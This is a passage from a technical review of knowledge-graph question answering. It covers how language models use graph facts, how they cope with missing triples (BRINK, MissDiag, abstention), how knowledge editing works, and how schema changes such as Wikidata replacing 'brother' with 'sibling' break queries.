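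*KoRe* (2026) compares supplying graph facts as text with supplying them as compact learned vectors while the model answers. On its main test set, Tri-REx, Hit@1 was 33.9% with text and 28.1% with vectors. The vectors take up less of the prompt but apparently lose some detail.

Other direct comparisons don't use a knowledge graph, but in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) used a similar structure, an invented hierarchy of 110 categories in which "gruds" are a type of "abmes" just as dogs are a type of mammal. They wrote the facts up as short articles, then either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on them or put them in its prompt. The model reversed and combined facts better when they were in the prompt. Neither method did well on categories for which the articles gave only one fact.

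The gap was much wider on the invented celebrities from the reversal experiment. The model reversed almost none of the facts correctly after fine-tuning, but nearly all of them when they were in its prompt. Berglund and colleagues had seen the same with GPT-3, where even the smallest version reversed at least 96.7% of the facts in its prompt.

Lampinen and colleagues were able to close most of the gap between fine-tuning and prompting by having a model read the facts, write out reversals and other conclusions, and add these to the training text. Fine-tuning on the expanded text sometimes worked better than putting the facts in the prompt. This method combines the facts before training, so someone would have to repeat the work when the facts change.

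Tang (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that storing retrieved text in adapters did not consistently beat putting it in the prompt, and that doing both gave the best results overall. The adapters also made the model more faithful to the retrieved text when that text conflicted with what the model had learned in training.

On this evidence, models generally use facts better when they read them than when they recall them. But Pulici's and Lampinen's groups put the right facts in the prompt, so their models didn't have to search. KGQAGen-10k shows how much of this advantage a system can lose when it has to find the triples itself.

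### How old the tested models are

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that have since been replaced. The papers in Wagner and colleagues' review mostly used GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2. Sui and colleagues ran GPT-4o between November 2024 and January 2025, and Xiang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini. The newest large model in Zhang and colleagues' tests was GPT-4.1. Pulici and colleagues used a recent but tiny model. None of these studies tested a flagship model from 2026, and none compared graph lookup with a model that could search the web.

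It is unclear whether newer models would gain less from a graph. In Sui and colleagues' experiment, weak and strong models alike gained about 20 points. On KGQAGen-10k, the needed triples helped LLaMA 2 twice as much as GPT-4o, which could already answer more of the questions without them. For public facts, smaller gains for stronger models seem more likely, because GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro already stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested. A web search could also find much of what is in Wikidata or DBpedia. Neither better recall nor a web search would give a model the facts in a company's private graph, so the benefit there should last longer. It isn't guaranteed, though, because the car manual test in Wagner and colleagues' review had a clearly poor result, although it was the only private-style test that did.

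## What happens when the graph lacks the fact?

If someone deletes (Ana, brother, Boris) from the family graph, four triples remain:

- (Ana, parent, Dora)
- (Dora, child, Boris)
- (Boris, born in, Ghent)
- (Ghent, country, Belgium)

The query for the country where Ana's brother was born now returns nothing, because no triple matches its first pattern. A system could abstain and tell the user that the graph records no brother for Ana. It could infer the missing triple by going from Ana to her parent Dora and then to Dora's child Boris. Or the model could guess from parametric memory, which might work if Ana were a celebrity but not if she appeared only in a company's customer records.

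The inference requires that Boris is male and a different person from Ana, but the graph contains neither fact. A program needs the second fact because Ana is Dora's child too, so following "parent" and then "child" can lead back to Ana, and in many formal ontologies two names may refer to the same entity unless a statement rules it out. A language model will probably fill in both facts from the names and answer "Belgium", as most people would. That answer is correct, but the four triples don't fully support it.

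### Two families, one graph

The four triples fit two families. In one, Boris is Ana's brother. In the other, Boris is Ana's sister and has an unusual name for a woman. A rule that accepts or rejects the claim "Boris is Ana's brother" using only the graph must give the same result for both families, because the graph is the same for both. The rule will therefore be wrong about one of them.

Li and Song (2026) prove the general version in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence*, for any rule that keeps or rejects a claim using only the question, the claim and the retrieved evidence. If two possible worlds produce the same evidence, and the claim is true in only one of them, no such rule can both keep every true claim that the graph lacks and reject every false claim that the graph doesn't support. Adding randomness to the rule doesn't help. A rule that keeps the claim with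 probability p is wrong with probability p in the world where the claim is false and 1 − p in the world where it is true, so reducing one error increases the other by the same amount.

A better search of the same graph can't solve this, because the deciding fact isn't in it, but information from outside the graph can. A model that learned from its training text that Boris is a man has information that the graph lacks, so the theorem doesn't limit it in the same way, although what it learned may be wrong.

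A system can also avoid the dilemma by not forcing every claim into "keep" or "reject". Li and Song use four labels:

| Label | When it applies | Example from the family graph |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Reliable triples back the claim | Boris was born in Ghent |
| Contradicted | Reliable triples conflict with the claim | Boris was born in Lille |
| Unsupported | Neither of these | Boris is Ana's brother |
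| Out of schema | The graph has no way to express the claim | Boris is afraid of dogs |

The claim about Lille is contradicted only because the family schema allows one birthplace per person. Without that rule it would be unsupported.

Rejecting every claim that the graph doesn't support amounts to making the closed-world assumption, which treats any fact missing from the graph as false. Li and Song accept this assumption if the graph covers the relevant entities, is complete for the relation in question and matches the period the question is about, and if the lookup's success rate is known.

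For other graphs they recommend a penalty instead of outright rejection. The system multiplies the model's own probability for each answer by a factor that shrinks as the answer fits the graph less well:

weight = model's probability × e^(−λ × penalty)

It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Here λ sets how strongly the graph counts. Suppose the model, from memory alone, gives France a probability of 0.7 and Belgium 0.3, and the complete family graph supports Belgium. With λ = 1 and penalties of 0 for Belgium and 2 for France, the weights are 0.30 for Belgium and 0.095 for France, which rescale to probabilities of 0.76 and 0.24. A strict rule would have cut France to zero, which would be a mistake if the graph were wrong or incomplete.

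The penalty has little effect when the deciding triple is missing. Both answers are then unsupported, and if they carry the same penalty, it cancels out in the rescaling and the model's original preference for France remains. The method avoids discarding a true answer too early, but the system still has to decide whether to give it. Li and Song suggest searching again, verifying the answer elsewhere or abstaining. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how well any of this works in practice.

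### BRINK: removing facts that other facts imply

Earlier tests with incomplete graphs deleted triples at random or along the path to the answer. This can make a question impossible to answer from the graph, so a low score may not reflect a weakness in the system. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* with a test called BRINK, which removes only triples that a system could in principle infer from the rest.

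To find such triples, they used AMIE3, a program that searches a graph for rules that often hold, such as:

parent(X, Z) and child(Z, Y) ⇒ sibling(X, Y)

AMIE3 gives each rule a confidence score:

confidence = cases where the conditions and the conclusion are both in the graph ÷ cases where the conditions are in the graph

Zhou and colleagues kept rules with a confidence of at least 0.3. For each rule, they removed up to 30 triples that it would predict, left the triples needed for the prediction, and had GPT-4 write a question about each removed triple. This removed about 10% of an artificial graph of families, 3% of a sample of Freebase and 0.2% of a large extract from Wikidata.

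They tested six systems on the complete and incomplete graphs. RoG, GNN-RAG and G-Retriever were trained on BRINK's training questions, and RoG and G-Retriever used LLaMA 2 (7B) as their language model. ToG, PoG and StructGPT used GPT-3.5 without this training. Most scores dropped noticeably when the triples were removed. On the Wikidata questions, with entity names visible, StructGPT's F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.40, while RoG and GNN-RAG fell from just under 0.8 to between 0.6 and 0.7. G-Retriever's score barely changed, but it was only about 0.3 on the complete graph.

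Training on similar questions seems to help, though it can make a system worse at easy cases. RoG handled missing triples better than PoG for most kinds of rule, but worse for symmetric relations such as "sibling", which hold in both directions.

In about 70% of the failures, the system had not retrieved any path that led to the answer. In the other 30%, it had retrieved one and still answered wrongly. In one of these cases, the question was who the actor Ian Holm's spouse was, and the removed triple was (Penelope Wilton, spouse, Ian Holm). The system retrieved (Ian Holm, spouse, Penelope Wilton), which answers the question directly, along with many irrelevant triples about award nominees. It answered "Marriage". This example shows that some BRINK questions require hardly any inference.

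Zhou and colleagues usually replaced entity names with random numbers so that a model couldn't answer from what it remembered about an entity such as Barack Obama. Scores rose substantially when they restored the names, but Freebase's official codes worked no better than random numbers. The researchers conclude that the models rely heavily on memory.

That is probably part of the explanation, but names also contain clues. The name "Boris" suggests a man, which is one of the two facts missing from the family graph. BRINK replaced "United States Dollar" with "1109", which removed the clue that the entity is a currency. A model might therefore do better with names even if it remembered nothing about the entities themselves.

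### What counts as inferable?

A minimum confidence of 0.3 is low, because it allows rules whose conclusions are missing from the graph in up to 70% of the cases where their conditions hold. Some of those conclusions may be true facts that nobody entered, and others may be false. The graph alone can't show which, so choosing rules raises the same problem as answering questions.

Take this rule, which would restore Ana's missing brother:

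parent(X, Z) and child(Z, Y) ⇒ brother(X, Y)

Suppose Dora has only these two children, Boris is male, and the graph is complete. The rule correctly predicts that Boris is Ana's brother and wrongly predicts that Ana is Boris's brother, so its confidence is 1/2, well above the threshold. If the program doesn't exclude cases where X and Y are the same person, the rule also predicts that Ana and Boris are each their own brother, so its confidence is only 1/4 and does not pass the threshold.

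Zhou and colleagues also applied a more lenient measure, with a minimum score of 0.4, to allow for gaps in the graph. It counts a prediction only if the graph records at least one relation of the predicted kind for the subject. Boris has no recorded brother, so the measure ignores the false prediction that Ana is his brother. With same-person cases excluded, the rule's score rises from 1/2 to 1, even though half of its predictions are false.

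These are minimum scores, and many of BRINK's rules may be far more reliable. The removed triples all came from the original graph, so the expected answers are at least right according to that graph. But the remaining triples don't always justify those answers. In one published example, person 139 is the father of person 14, and person 205 is the uncle of person 14. The rule concludes that 205 is 139's brother, but he could equally be the brother of 14's mother. BRINK would mark a system wrong for declining to choose, even though the system would have good reason to decline.

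To check whether the questions could be answered, Zhou and colleagues gave language models the remaining evidence along with the rule itself. GPT-4o found 90% to 94% of the removed answers, and GPT-3.5 found 84% to 88%. This shows that the models can apply a rule they are given, but not that the rule is sound or that a careful reader would draw the same conclusion from the triples alone. BRINK is therefore better understood as a test of plausible guesses from a graph than of strict deduction.

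### Which missing facts do the most damage?

BRINK removes one kind of triple. *MissDiag* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of choosing which triples to remove: at random, near the entities named in the question, near the answer, or by relation type, starting with the most common. All four were tested on the same 1,050 questions from KGQAGen-10k. Each question came with a small graph of supporting evidence, and the main experiment removed up to 30% of that graph's triples, always leaving at least one.

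The table shows how many F1 points some of the systems gained or lost. NSM and ReaRev are older graph networks trained for this task. ToG and Generate-on-Graph are graph agents that used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. The last two rows show language models that had the triples in their prompts.

| System | F1, complete graph | Random | Near question | By relation | Near answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
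| NSM | 46.7 | −3.0 | +24.1 | +5.2 | −12.1 |
| ReaRev | 80.8 | −4.5 | +1.2 | −2.7 | −11.9 |
| ToG | 79.5 | −7.0 | −3.9 | −6.0 | −11.4 |
| Generate-on-Graph | 81.7 | −12.1 | −2.3 | −8.9 | −19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.3 | −11.1 | −3.0 | −7.4 | −21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90.0 | −6.7 | −1.2 | −5.5 | −17.0 |

Removing triples near the answer lowered scores the most for all 13 systems in the study, by 10.3 to 21.3 points. Removing triples near the question's entities did little harm and sometimes helped. Wang and colleagues suggest that these triples can distract a system, which would fit the rise in NSM's score from 46.7 to 70.8 after their removal.

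Triples near the question may still matter. In the complete family graph, this kind of removal would delete both of Ana's triples, including the one about her brother. The three remaining triples would be about Dora's child, his birthplace and its country. A model could still answer "Belgium" and get a full F1 score, although nothing in the graph would connect Ana with Boris.

The large losses near the answer are also hard to interpret. In the family graph, this removal would delete Boris's birthplace and Ghent's country, and Belgium would no longer appear anywhere. A system that answers only from the graph should then decline to answer, which would give it an F1 of zero. Some of the lost points may therefore come from systems rightly declining to answer.

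Losing triples did more damage when less other evidence was available. For the four language models that answered directly from the triples, losing those near the answer lowered scores by an average of 26.7 points when the question's graph was small, but only 7.4 when it was large. Scores fell by 30.2 points on questions with several answers and by 14.4 on questions with one. The pattern held when the scoring accepted different wordings of an answer. All the language models had between 7 and 14 billion weights, so larger ones may be less affected.

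### Filling the gap from memory

Generate-on-Graph, a graph agent from 2024, fills gaps in the graph with what the language model learned in training. The model searches the graph step by step, and when it can't find a triple, it writes one itself and continues as if the graph had contained it. It might correctly supply (Ana, brother, Boris) if Ana were a celebrity, but if she were someone the model hadn't learned about, it would have only the names and the triples it had already collected to draw on.

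BRINK exposes this weakness because it hides the names. Zhou and colleagues adapted Generate-on-Graph to the test and found that, on the family graph, it gave at least one correct answer to 60% of the questions with all triples present and 58% with some removed. This measure misses most of the loss, because a person can have several brothers and BRINK usually deletes the triple for only one of them. Among the questions with at least one correct answer, the share that included the answer whose triple was deleted fell from 96% to 28%. As a share of all questions, that fell from about 58% to 16% on the family graph and from about 26% to 5% on the Freebase sample.

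Hiding the names puts a system designed to use memory at a disadvantage, so these figures are weak evidence of how it would do with public facts. MissDiag is a less extreme test, but Generate-on-Graph still lost more than ToG or PoG on it when triples near the answer were missing. This may be partly because Qwen2.5-7B has a fairly small store of facts.

### Filling the gap from the graph's own patterns

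*Explore-over-Graph* (El Khatib and Difallah, 2026) restores missing triples with graph embeddings, which are vectors used to score how plausible a triple is. A language model splits the question into smaller ones, and the system then searches the graph in repeated steps. At each entity, it considers both the relations recorded there and those common among entities of the same type. Ana is a person, and many people in a typical graph have a recorded brother, so the system would consider "brother" even though the graph records none for her. It then uses the embeddings to rank every entity as a possible brother, and the language model picks from the top of the list.

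For the tests on WebQSP and CWQ, 40% of the triples on the path to each answer were removed, along with any other relation between the same two entities. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly by the proposed system, by ToG, which only follows recorded triples, and by the same language model reasoning step by step without a graph.

| Question set | Model | No graph | ToG | Explore-over-Graph |
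|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | GPT-3.5 | 76.0 | 63.4 | 77.6 |
| WebQSP | GPT-5.5 | 79.1 | 78.6 | 83.8 |
| WebQSP | Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7 | 78.6 | 85.4 |
| CWQ | GPT-3.5 | 54.1 | 37.9 | 55.7 |
| CWQ | GPT-5.5 | 74.0 | 74.1 | 75.9 |
| CWQ | Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.8 | 68.2 | 68.8 |

ToG with an incomplete graph did clearly better than no graph in only one of the six comparisons. With GPT-3.5, it did much worse, so an incomplete graph can lower scores. Explore-over-Graph always scored higher than no graph, but often not by much. El Khatib and Difallah describe its scores as well above those of the models alone, which seems generous for CWQ, where the gains with GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.5 were less than two points.

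They also compared Explore-over-Graph with Generate-on-Graph, using scores reported by Generate-on-Graph's developers. With GPT-4, Explore-over-Graph scored 83.5% on WebQSP and 64.7% on CWQ, while Generate-on-Graph scored 80.3% and 60.4%. Zhang and colleagues found many wrong reference answers in these question sets, so differences of a few points are weak evidence that one system is better.

With 40% of the key triples missing, removing the embeddings lowered the GPT-3.5 version's score on WebQSP from 77.6% to 62.0%. Suggesting relations by entity type also helped. When the system could choose only among relations recorded at the question's entity, the right one was among its choices 80% of the time on the complete graph but 35% on the incomplete one. With suggestions, the figure was still 78% on the incomplete graph.

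However, the method has to learn its patterns from the same incomplete graph. The right entity had an average rank of 2 in the embedding's list on the complete WebQSP graph, 15 with 40% of the key triples missing, and 51 with 80% missing. Most of the system's wrong answers therefore came from searches that never reached the right entity. On BRINK's Wikidata questions, the system's F1 dropped from 0.71 to 0.52, still the best result on the incomplete graph among systems not trained on such questions.

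An embedding also ranks somebody first even if Ana has no brother. The language model may reject every candidate, but if it picks one, the path looks the same as one made of recorded triples. An answer based on a predicted triple isn't supported in the same sense as one based on recorded triples, so a system should at least mark which steps it predicted.

Other methods use the graph structure around a missing fact without adding a triple. *Topology-Aware Reasoning over Incomplete Knowledge Graph with Graph-Based Soft Prompting* (2026) describes a method that gives the language model a learned summary of the surrounding subgraph. *Beyond Explicit Edges* describes a system that uses similarity between embeddings to work around missing links, mainly in graphs built from documents.

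The most cautious option is to look for another path through the recorded triples. *GR-Agent* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model three tools for this. The first lists the chains of relations that start at an entity, such as "parent → son". The second fills a chain with actual entities, and the third answers the question from the chains the model selects as relevant. If the short chains don't yield an answer, the model can request longer ones.

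Their example is close to Ana's case. The graph has no triple for Justin Bieber's brother, but it records his parent, Jeremy Bieber, and Jeremy's son, Jaxon. The relation "son" shows that Jaxon is male, which "child" would not, so the model only has to check that Justin and Jaxon are different people. Zhou and colleagues report that GR-Agent did better than other methods that need no training, and about as well as trained ones, on both complete and incomplete graphs. GR-Agent can't help when the graph has no other path to the answer.

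### Filling the gap from text

A system can also look for the missing fact in documents. *Plan Then Retrieve* (2025) describes Graph-RFT, which searches the web when the graph lacks the information it needs. Graph-RFT searched more often as the graph became less complete, and it beat Generate-on-Graph at every level of incompleteness tested.

An apparent advantage of documents is that a system can check a proposed triple against them before using it. Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026), in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, asked whether that check separates true triples from false ones. They deleted triples from Freebase, so they knew which ones a system should restore. They then searched 6,040 Wikipedia articles for passages that supported the restored triples, and used a separate language model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge whether the passages did.

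Between 76% and 96% of the correct triples had no supporting passage, even when the search covered the full text of every article. Some passages mentioned both entities but did not state the triple. For example, the only passage for (English, spoken in, Cyprus) was about King James II of Cyprus. For Generate-on-Graph on CWQ, a narrower search found no support for 96% of the correct triples and 96% of the incorrect ones, so a lack of support did not indicate whether a triple was true.

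Some of these facts may still be verifiable. The search required a single passage to mention both entities and state the relation, so it missed facts that a reader could piece together from several passages. It also left out tables and the wider web. But the result shows that a check against a limited set of documents can reject many true facts.

Kang and colleagues also built a system, TGComplete, that takes proposed triples from retrieved passages and discards those without enough support. It scores each one as follows:

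score = 0.35 × agreement between articles + 0.65 × model's judgement

A language model rates whether the passages imply the triple, giving 1 for yes, 0.6 for unsure and 0 for no. The system accepts a triple with a score of at least 0.5 unless it conflicts with a recorded one. If it rejects the triple, it searches again up to twice with the same threshold. A triple rated 0.6 can still pass if enough articles mention both entities.

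The table compares it with Generate-on-Graph when 40% of the key triples are deleted. Both systems used Qwen2.5-7B and answered 300 questions from each set.

| | Generate-on-Graph, CWQ | TGComplete, CWQ | Generate-on-Graph, WebQSP | TGComplete, WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted triples that matched a deleted one | 2.6% | 15.2% | 13.5% | 21.4% |
| Rejected triples that were correct | none rejected | 24.4% | none rejected | 50.2% |
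| Questions answered correctly | 39.3% | 38.3% | 64.0% | 68.3% |

TGComplete was more selective, but most of the triples it accepted did not match a deleted one, and up to half of those it rejected were correct. Neither difference in answers was statistically significant, but with so few questions, a real gap of several points could have gone undetected.

Discarding so many correct triples made little difference because few answers depended on them. Of Generate-on-Graph's correct answers on CWQ, 66% were reachable through recorded triples alone. Another 31% were not reachable even with the added triples, so the model had apparently supplied them from memory. Only about 3% depended on an added triple without textual support. In much of what looks like successful graph repair, the model may therefore just be recalling the answer.

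### Declining to answer

After TGComplete rejects a doubtful triple, the model can still answer the question from memory rather than decline to answer. Two people reviewed a sample of answers without knowing which system had written them, and could verify only 6.7% of TGComplete's and 5.0% of Generate-on-Graph's.

A system that abstains from whole answers needs a confidence score and a threshold below which it declines to answer. Li and Song show that the threshold guarantees a maximum average error rate, provided the score is calibrated, meaning that 80% of answers scored 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other score. If the system then answers only when the score is at least 0.9, no more than 10% of its answers will be wrong on average.

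A score for how well an answer fits the graph isn't automatically calibrated. A developer has to compare the scores with known correct answers, and the calibration may not hold for parts of the graph with more gaps. For example, a score calibrated on film stars could be badly wrong for people the graph records almost nothing about.

The usual scoring also discourages abstention. Hit@1 and F1 give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a guess with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average over abstaining. If a wrong answer scored −1, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average. Every question in BRINK and MissDiag has an expected answer, even when the evidence for it is no longer in the graph, so neither can show whether a system abstains when it should.

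A model that declines to answer can still give the user related facts from the graph. For the family graph, it could reply, "Ana's parent Dora has a child, Boris, who was born in Belgium. The graph does not record whether Boris is Ana's brother." This is more useful than "I don't know", and every part of it follows from the graph.

### Gaps in trained-in knowledge

A missing triple is harder to notice when the developer has trained the model on the graph. A query to the graph returns an empty result, which can prompt a system to search elsewhere or abstain. A model trained on the four remaining triples gets no such signal and can still produce a fluent answer about Ana's brother. Hron and colleagues trained models only on a knowledge graph, and those models hallucinated at least half the time on facts left out of their training.

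Such a model might infer the missing fact about Ana's brother, but this seems unlikely because Moiseev and colleagues' T5 hardly improved at combining two triples.

Most models also learn from ordinary text, which can make up for gaps in a graph. GPT-5.5 answered 74.0% of the CWQ questions without any graph, almost exactly its score when it used ToG to search the incomplete graph. A missing triple may therefore do little harm when the fact is well known.

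A developer could train the model to answer "I don't know" when the graph lacks a fact. But the model may have learned some of the missing facts correctly from other text, and this training could teach it to withhold them.

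## What happens when the facts or the schema change?

A query can also come back empty when the graph contains the answer, because somebody has changed how the graph stores it. This is a schema change, unlike a correction to Boris's birthplace, which changes a fact. A developer may also connect a model to another graph, where all the relations are unfamiliar. Updated facts are mainly a problem for models that hold facts in their weights, while schema changes and new graphs are mainly a problem for systems that look facts up.

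### Updating a fact

Suppose an editor learns that Boris was born in Lille and replaces (Boris, born in, Ghent) with (Boris, born in, Lille). If the graph contains (Lille, country, France), the query for the country where Ana's brother was born now returns France. Every other query that relies on Boris's birthplace also uses the corrected triple, without further edits.

This works only if the graph stores the fact once. If it also contained (Boris, country of birth, Belgium), a query that used that triple would still return Belgium. The system also has to query the current graph, not an old copy like the frozen copies of Freebase used in many experiments.

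A model trained on the old triple will go on answering "Ghent" until the developer retrains it, which is expensive and can damage other facts. Knowledge editing is a cheaper alternative that changes the weights for one fact directly. MEMIT, a widely used method, treats some of the model's layers as lookup tables. When the model reads "Boris", a weight matrix W turns a vector k, which stands for Boris, into a vector that carries what the model associates with him. MEMIT finds a vector v* that would lead the model to answer "Lille", and then computes a change Δ to the weights so that

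(W + Δ)k ≈ v*

while the outputs for many other subjects stay close to what they were.

This can make the model give the new answer to the edited question, but the facts that follow from it often don't change. A test called RippleEdits checks for this. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) explains several of its categories with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling. *SUIT* (2025) reports scores for MEMIT and two newer methods, AlphaEdit and SUIT, on 100 single edits about well-known entities:

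| What the test checks | Example after the edit | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the new object | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 25.6% | 48.2% | 49.7% |
| The subject described through another fact | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Another name for the subject | Who is the sibling of Prince Rogers Nelson? | 13.1% | 100% | 100% |
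| Logical consequences | Who is the new sibling's sibling? | 18.8% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| Facts that should stay the same | Who is Prince's mother? | 22.0% | 59.7% | 50.0% |

The second row covers the same kind of question as "Where was Ana's brother born?" after an edit to Boris's birthplace. All three methods scored zero on it, although the expected answer is simply the new object. *PropMEND* (2025) warns that a model can pass some of these tests just by repeating the edited fact, so a pass may not show that the model has combined facts.

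Scores of exactly 0% and 100% suggest that some rows are based on only a few questions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used the same kind of test on models that fill in text in any order. It could compare logical consequences on only eight or nine edits per model, and the scores were 50% and 33%. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but both sets of results show low scores for logical consequences.

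*ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to carry an edit over to the facts it implies. A developer whose graph has a formal ontology could take many of these rules from it. This suits direct consequences, such as the new sibling's own sibling, but far more multi-hop questions depend on a fact. *ChainEdit* and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) merge the first two rows of the table into one "reasoning" score. A simple average of AlphaEdit's two scores would be 24%, which would hide the zero.

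### When "brother" becomes "sibling"

Take the original family graph, with Boris born in Ghent, and add a sister, Clara, who was born in Lille. The graph stores the siblings as (Ana, brother, Boris) and (Ana, sister, Clara). Its maintainers then decide to use a single relation, "sibling", and to record gender separately:

- (Ana, sibling, Boris)
- (Boris, gender, male)
- (Ana, sibling, Clara)
- (Clara, gender, female)

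Nothing about the family has changed, but the query for the country where Ana's brother was born now depends on how it looks for the brother:

| Pattern for Ana's brother | People found | Countries returned |
|---|---|---|
| (Ana, brother, ?x) | nobody | none |
| (Ana, sibling, ?x) | Boris and Clara | Belgium and France |
| (Ana, sibling, ?x) and (?x, gender, male) | Boris | Belgium |

The first query is still valid SPARQL, so the database returns an empty result and no error message. A model could easily take this to mean that Ana has no brother. The second query is a loose repair, and its mistake is harder to notice because the result includes the right answer. This query would get an F1 of 0.67, but full marks under a scoring rule that accepts any output containing the reference answer.

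The third query is correct, but it needs an extra triple that gives Boris's gender. If nobody has recorded that triple, the query returns nothing, although a query on the old graph would have returned the answer.

According to Metilli and Paolini's *Non-Binary Gender Representation in Wikidata*, Wikidata's editors made this change in 2017, when they replaced "brother" and "sister" with "sibling" because the old relations left no way to record a non-binary person's family. They had already replaced "uncle" and "aunt" with "relative" in 2013, and moved the exact relationship into a qualifier, a note attached to the triple. But "mother" and "father" were still separate relations in March 2022, because proposals to merge them had failed. A model that has learned the gender-neutral pattern from "sibling" might therefore search for "parent" and miss most of the parents in the graph.

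The gender data also has gaps and errors. Metilli and Paolini report that 93.8% of people in Wikidata had a recorded gender by June 2015. If the figure was similar for people's brothers in 2017, a correctly rewritten query would have missed about 6% of them. Programs had filled in much of this data, sometimes by guessing gender from first names, so the query could also have returned a sister whose first name is usually male.

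The schema's wording can make the loose repair more likely. CityGraph copies its entry for *sibling (P3373)* from Wikidata, and the entry lists both "brother" and "sister" as alternative names. A program that matches "brother" against these names will find the right relation, but it still needs to add the condition that the sibling is male.

A schema change can also remove only part of a result. In 2014, Wikidata's editors changed its classes so that "transgender female" no longer counted as a kind of "female". A query for all women then left out trans women until editors reversed the change in 2016. The result was still very long, so neither a user nor a language model could have told from it that anyone was missing.

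Models with trained-in facts have an advantage here because they never use the graph's relation names. A model that learned the sentence "Boris is Ana's brother" can still give that answer after the change. If the developer later trains it on the new version of the graph, the program that turns triples into sentences will need to combine "sibling" with "gender" to produce the same sentence.

### Which parts of a lookup system break?

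Choosing the right relation is difficult even when the schema stays the same. *Towards Researcher Agents for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (Soru and Oyewale, 2026) describes an agent that writes queries for DBpedia and revises its own prompts and code. The agent reached only 22% accuracy, and the main obstacle was choosing relations, not SPARQL syntax. A schema change makes this harder because several parts of a lookup system may contain the old relation names.

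A language model may remember codes from an old version of the schema. *Natural Language Knowledge Graph Query Execution* (Fitch, 2026) cites experiments in which models wrote real Wikidata codes that the prompt had hidden. A model that memorised the code for "brother" could keep using it after Wikidata had retired the relation.

Trained retrievers can fail in a similar way. A RoG plan such as "brother → born in → country" would find nothing after the change. SubgraphRAG's text vectors would probably place "sibling" close to "brother", so it would probably score Boris and Clara equally well, and the answering model would have to distinguish between them.

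Example queries go out of date too. A system that retrieves an old example about someone's brother shows the model a relation that no longer exists. After each schema change, repeating Smeros and colleagues' check for empty results would catch this case, but not an old query that has lost only some of its results.

The last part is the system's stored description of the schema. Some systems check a query against this description before running it. If the description is out of date, the check will reject the correct relation, "sibling", and may suggest "brother" instead.

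### What schema information adds

Fitch also cites a striking result for GPT-4o, which scored an F1 of 0.08 on bioinformatics queries without schema information, and 0.91 with schema information, example queries and a check on the finished query. The figures come from Emonet, Bolleman and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based SPARQL Query Generation from Natural Language over Federated Knowledge Graphs*, who developed an earlier version of the system that Smeros and colleagues later entered in the competition. They used 13 questions and ran each one three times:

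| What GPT-4o received | Right result | Different result | No result | Error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples or schema | 3 | 0 | 36 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Examples and schema | 33 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Examples, schema and check | 34 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |

Without help, GPT-4o wrote valid SPARQL queries that returned no results in 36 of 39 attempts. It could evidently write the query language but not use the names in these graphs correctly. The gain from adding help is far too large to be luck, though 13 questions are too few to make the exact scores reliable. The results also don't show how much the schema contributed, because Emonet and colleagues always supplied it together with the examples.

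The check compares each relation in the query with a list of relations that entities of that type can have, and gives the model the valid ones. With GPT-4o, it mostly replaced empty results with results that differed from the correct one. This was clearer with GPT-4o mini, where empty results fell from 18 to 9, but differing results rose from 7 to 18 and correct ones fell from 13 to 11. A differing result may be partly right, but it is easier to mistake for the answer than an empty result is. With GPT-4o, the full system cost about 5 cents per question, ten times as much as asking the model directly.

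A language model can work from schema information without examples if the schema includes clear explanations. Fitch describes an earlier experiment that tested an open model with 27 billion weights on 21 questions about brain-imaging data. The model answered all of them correctly when its prompt contained the full ontology, 81% without the ontology's explanatory comments, and 5% with only the structure. The ontology's designers had built it for use with language models, so few existing graphs would do as well.

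For graphs with less helpful schemas, Fitch adds a layer of clear names. The model writes its query with those names, and a program translates them into the graph's relations before running the query. One clear name can stand for several triples, so "brother" could become "sibling" plus "gender is male". On 1,000 questions about DBLP, a graph of computer science publications, this layer raised exact matches by 25 points. Fitch had revised these questions for clarity, which may have raised the scores.

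Such a layer could also handle many schema changes. If the graph replaced "brother" with "sibling", someone would still have to notice the change, but the developer would rewrite only one translation rule and could keep the same prompt and examples.

### Different words for the same relation

*Text2GraphQuery-Bench* (Lyu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models cope when the words in a question differ from those in the schema. A language model replaced schema names in the questions with similar words, much as a user might ask for Ana's "male sibling" when the schema has "brother". The graph was unchanged, and the prompt still showed the correct schema. Qwen3.7-Max, the model tested, had to write queries in GQL, a new standard language for graph databases, without seeing any examples.

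Its accuracy fell by 1.26 percentage points on average over six subject areas, from 46.89% to 45.63%. The largest drop was 5.34 points, on questions about manufacturing production. Accuracy on questions about payments rose by 1.70 points, but that change was not statistically significant.

The average drop was small partly because of how Lyu and colleagues chose the replacement words. They accepted a new word only if the original was closer to it in meaning than any other name in the schema. They expect larger losses in practice, where schemas and users are less tidy. The test suggests that a recent model with an up-to-date schema can handle synonyms. It doesn't cover an out-of-date schema, or a change such as "brother" to "sibling", where replacing one word with another isn't enough.

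How users phrase a question seems to matter much more. When Lyu and colleagues phrased questions in business terms, without mentioning the graph's structure or explaining the assumptions behind the questions, Qwen3.7-Max got fewer than 10% right in every subject area, even with three example queries in its prompt.

### Reading the schema from the graph

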